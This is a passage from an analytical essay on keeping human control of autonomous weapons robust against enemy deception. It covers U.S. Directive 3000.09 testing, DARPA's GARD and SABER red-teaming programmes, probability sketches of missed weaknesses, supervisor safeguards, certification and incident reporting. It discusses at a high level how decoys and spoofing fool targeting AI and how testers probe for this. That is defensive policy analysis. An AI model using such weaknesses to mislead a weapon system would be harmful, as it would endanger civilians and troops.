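States may have had a less principled reason for not addressing deception. Their armies use decoys and expect to keep using them, and a debate about how well autonomous weapons resist deception would invite questions about the weaknesses of their own weapons.

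## What could make human control hold up against deception?

The Geneva text doesn't seem to mention deception by an opponent, but American weapons policy does. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work against opponents who use realistic countermeasures. Testers try to find weaknesses before a weapon is used in combat. Other proposed safeguards would limit the harm from weaknesses that testers miss, help a supervisor catch the resulting errors, or prevent the same error from happening again.

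### Testing against an opponent who adapts

The directive's testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. If the labelling software counts as part of a weapon, these rules could therefore help the officer who approves a strike on a mislabelled farm trailer. The Geneva rules do not cover that officer.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. A modified version needs new approval if it will face countermeasures substantially different from those the officials considered. Testers must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, which might have answered Moore's complaint about six-month updates. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' approvals in urgent cases, though the waiver clause doesn't mention the separate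 duty to test.

The directive allows for some mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and Pentagon officials decide what is acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy, and President Trump ordered it to do so on 5 June 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it had 90 days to update the directive and must then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and no new version seems to have become public by early December, though one may exist.

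The order aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that opponents might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting American troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict US bases or flights. The purpose of the deception would then be to make the weapon hit the wrong target, as in Kwik's occupied town. Gallego cited no case of this, but the motive is plausible. Testers who only check whether decoys protect the real target could overlook this kind of deception.

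#### What DARPA has tried

DARPA (2019) explained that its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) began because existing defences protected software only against specific attacks defined in advance. Such defences are meant to keep the software's answer from changing when someone has interfered with the scene, or to warn that something looks wrong. GARD's researchers built a public test bed, Armory, where developers can try a defence against known attacks and vary the scenario (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 after passing some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek of DARPA called its defences state of the art, but a commander can't judge from that how often a defended weapon would still fail.

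A newer programme, SABER, addresses AI already in military use. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the software. SABER aims to build a model "red team", a group that plays the opponent. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in a DARPA article that there was no well-developed way to assess systems in service. In its description of the programme, DARPA calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" and says nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DARPA was making the case for a new programme, so it had no reason to play down the danger. SABER's findings on particular weapons would probably stay secret.

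#### Why a pass proves little

Nobody can list every object, angle and kind of light that a weapon might encounter, so testers can only sample them. The opponent has an easier job, since it needs to find just one weakness the testers missed.

Suppose a weapon has 20 weaknesses, and the testers have a 90 percent chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent, and on average two remain. If an opponent has a 30 percent chance of finding any given weakness, the chance that it finds at least one that the testers missed is

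1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.3)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 46 percent.

Without the testing, the probability would have been 1 − 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or more than 99.9 percent. Testing helps a great deal, but a weapon that has passed would still have an almost even chance of meeting a deception that works. The calculation assumes that testers and opponents search independently. If both try the obvious things first, testing helps more, because the remaining weaknesses are ones the opponent would also struggle to find. It helps less if the opponent thinks of things that never occur to the testers. This is a good reason to include soldiers as well as engineers in a red team, since the Marines who got past DARPA's sensor needed only a day.

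The testing also needs an office able to carry it out. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft of the annual defence bill that would write into law the requirement to test against adaptive opponents. The draft would give the job to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), warned in June that the push to field weapons faster could outpace that office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

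Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was more dangerous than imperfect alignment. Troops may die because a weapon they need is still in testing. But fielding the weapon sooner helps less if an opponent can trick it into attacking the wrong target, and the army may then have to withdraw it anyway.

### Limits on what the weapon may do

No test will find every weakness, so it makes sense to limit the harm an unnoticed error can cause. A commander can allow fewer target types, a shorter mission or a smaller area, or use the weapon only where there are no civilians. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The Geneva text contains similar limits.

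No experiment seems to have tested these limits against decoys. The case for them is mostly arithmetic, and it is fairly strong because much of it holds whichever decoy the opponent uses.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow software to choose moving targets, subject to a person's approval, if the surroundings are predictable enough and a human has confirmed that no civilians or civilian objects are present. That confirmation soon goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles use a road at random times, one every two hours on average. If a commander has just checked that the road is empty, the chance that a vehicle arrives is about 8 percent during a ten-minute mission and 86 percent during a four-hour one.

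Limits on search time and area can greatly reduce a weapon's military value. Loitering munitions are useful because they can wait for hours, and a ten-minute limit removes most of that ability. Small search areas are also a problem when the target moves. A rocket launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 35 square kilometres after five minutes, and more than 1,250 after half an hour. An army with slow intelligence would therefore have to choose between a large search area and losing the target.

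An opponent may also respond to a "no civilians" rule by parking its launchers beside houses. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but a rule that makes shielding work gives an unscrupulous army another reason to do it.

Limits on target types are weaker, because they depend on the weapon recognising its target. They can also allow more than they seem to. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby. If they may, any decoy tank in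 the area could draw an attack under an approval meant for the original formation.

### A better-informed supervisor

Supervisors need independent information, time and a reason to doubt, but two accidents show that an organisation can have some of these and still fail. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes both. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar plane had given the helicopters permission to be there, but the controller talking to the F-15 pilots from the same plane was never told. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse.

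Neither case involved deception. The pilots had little time, and the information that would have stopped them was aboard another aircraft. Planners usually have days or weeks to prepare a strike on a building, but the reviewers of the embassy target still missed the wrong coordinates. Extra time may therefore help little unless reviewers also have a second, independent source, and that source is useless unless its information reaches the person making the decision.

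To help reviewers catch deception, an army could cap the number of targets each one handles in an hour, or require confirmation from a different kind of sensor before a strike. Either measure would slow attacks down, and much of the military appeal of targeting software is its speed.

Training operators on cases where the system has been deceived would cost less. The directive already requires training that helps operators understand a system's limits under possible "adversary actions". The West Point cadets' results suggest that people who are better at recognising aircraft are also harder to mislead, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether training on some decoys helps operators recognise new ones.

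An army could also slip recorded decoys into a reviewer's ordinary work, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 proposals came from deception, and only about one in five of the reviewer's rejections was right. If the army added 100 decoys, the same reviewer would correctly reject 72 of the 120 false targets and wrongly reject 49 sound ones. Almost six rejections in ten would then be right, so doubting the machine would no longer seem to be usually a mistake. The reviewer would also learn the true answer for the planted cases. However, the reviewer would have a tenth more work, and would practice only on decoys that the army already knew about.

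#### Holding fire when sources disagree

If the camera shows a launcher and the second sensor doesn't, somebody needs a rule for what to do. One proposal is not to fire. Whether that is wise depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a real target, *B* the benefit of hitting a real one, and *H* the harm of hitting something else. Firing does more good than harm on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

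*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a wrong hit would do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the commander should be more than 90 percent sure of the target. Firing an interceptor to protect a city may require much less certainty, because a wrong shot usually just wastes a missile, while a missed warhead kills people. If a wrong shot does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, a 20 percent chance that the threat is real is enough. Holding fire is therefore a sensible default for attacks near civilians but often a bad one for air defence. The law also restricts what commanders may do when they are in doubt, however they weigh the stakes.

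An opponent that knows disagreement prevents a strike can protect a launcher just by making the other side unsure what it is, without passing it off as something else. White, Kwik and Velenczei's "compliance paradox" also applies here, since the more careful army is easier to hold off. The rule is harder to exploit if disagreement leads to another look, because the opponent then gains only a delay. However, a launcher may need only a few minutes to drive away. An army that adopts the rule has to accept that it will sometimes lose real targets to protect people who might have been beside false ones.

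### Different weapons, different levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules because requiring close supervision of every weapon would disable some useful defences, while relying on planning alone would permit too much. The "if" part would describe what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part would specify the human role. A weapon whose software lets it learn, loiter or operate in a swarm would require stricter human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that states that rely on automatic guns to defend against missiles will accept a strict general rule if they can negotiate exceptions.

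This seems better than a single standard, given the stakes in the formula above. An exception for defending a ship makes sense partly because hesitation there can be deadly.

However, an opponent may be able to influence the facts the rules depend on. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept mere approval for a target that people have identified and mapped beforehand, because the real decision came earlier. But if a decoy fooled the planners, it has already passed the more careful check, and the final reviewer sees a picture that matches the map. The rules could require a fresh, independent check when the opponent is known to use decoys of that kind of target.

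Outsiders would also find it hard to tell which rule applied. Just Security's article says that Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drones as able to complete a mission while an operator only watches, but that in practice the operator reportedly has to approve each strike. The level of control depends on an army's orders, which it can change overnight without visibly altering the drone. States would probably have to rely on records of how each weapon was used, and many would refuse to share them.

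### Certifying the weapon before use

The Technology and Society article proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". On this view, a tired or frightened person with a few seconds to decide doesn't have much real control. People control a weapon best beforehand, when senior officers certify that a target is legitimate and engineers certify that the weapon can find it. Under this proposal, a weapon that has to recognise moving or unexpected targets should first be proven significantly better than humans in similar circumstances.

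In the author's view, Tomahawk cruise missiles meet the standard for mapped buildings because they compare the scene below with stored images and use no machine learning. The tyres at Engels-2 may have been an attempt to confuse that kind of matching, though a building is harder to disguise than a bomber. Learned vision did not meet the standard in 2019 because engineers couldn't predict when it would misidentify something. Vision software has improved a good deal since then, but the Pentagon still lacked a good way to assess such weaknesses in 2025, which is why SABER exists.

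Certification lets people do the careful work when they have time, and unlike supervision, it doesn't depend on a radio link. But software that makes fewer errors than humans on average can still make more when an opponent chooses the decoys. Suppose people mistake 30 percent of each of two kinds of decoy for real targets, while software mistakes none of the first kind and half of the second. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the software is wrong about 25 percent of the decoys and people are wrong about 30 percent. An opponent who learns of the software's weakness will use only the second kind, and the software will then be wrong half the time. Certification should depend on how the software performs against the kind of decoy that fools it most often, among those testers can find, and should lapse when troops report one that fools it more often.

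The article would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. That would give them a reason to look for weaknesses before a sale, but it might also make them slower to admit weaknesses afterwards. An army could both certify a weapon and supervise it, and probably should if the weapon uses learned recognition near civilians.

### Keeping people off the target list

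A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would protect Kwik's villagers without relying on a supervisor to notice anything. It would also be easier to explain to soldiers than a rule about levels of control, and it would remove the errors with the worst consequences.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people wouldn't protect them from weapons aimed at objects, since software meant for vehicles can mark a person as a target, as the sensor company's demonstration showed. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a software update could make a drone that had attacked only tanks target people too, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference.

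Armies that gave up automatic guns at bases and borders might have to put more soldiers in danger there. An opponent can deceive those soldiers too, but usually only one patrol at a time.

### Reporting what went wrong

None of these safeguards will stop every first use of a new deception, but incident reporting is meant to prevent the same deception from working repeatedly. The Senate committee's draft, as described by the Arms Control Association, would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Congress could still change the draft.

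Near misses matter because an army may count a destroyed decoy as a success. If it recognises a share *r* of its mistaken strikes as mistakes, it will make an average of 1/*r* of them up to and including the first one it recognises. An army that recognises one in twenty will therefore make an average of 20 mistaken strikes before anyone can warn other units or update the software. If analysts routinely check what a weapon hit and recognise half of the mistakes, the average falls to two.

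The Pentagon may not collect the information. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps Pentagon staff learn the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

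Armies will want to keep the reports secret. They can do so and still get most of the benefit, as long as the right crews, engineers and testers can read them. Sharing the reports with allies who have bought the same weapon is harder, even though those allies may be the next to face the decoy.

Reporting also creates evidence, which can discourage people from doing it. A commander who has reported a deception can't later call the same mistake unforeseeable, and a crew may fear punishment for admitting that it hit a trailer. Protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes would help, as long as it didn't also protect those who ignored the reports. Without such protection, the units that meet the most decoys would have the most reason not to report them.
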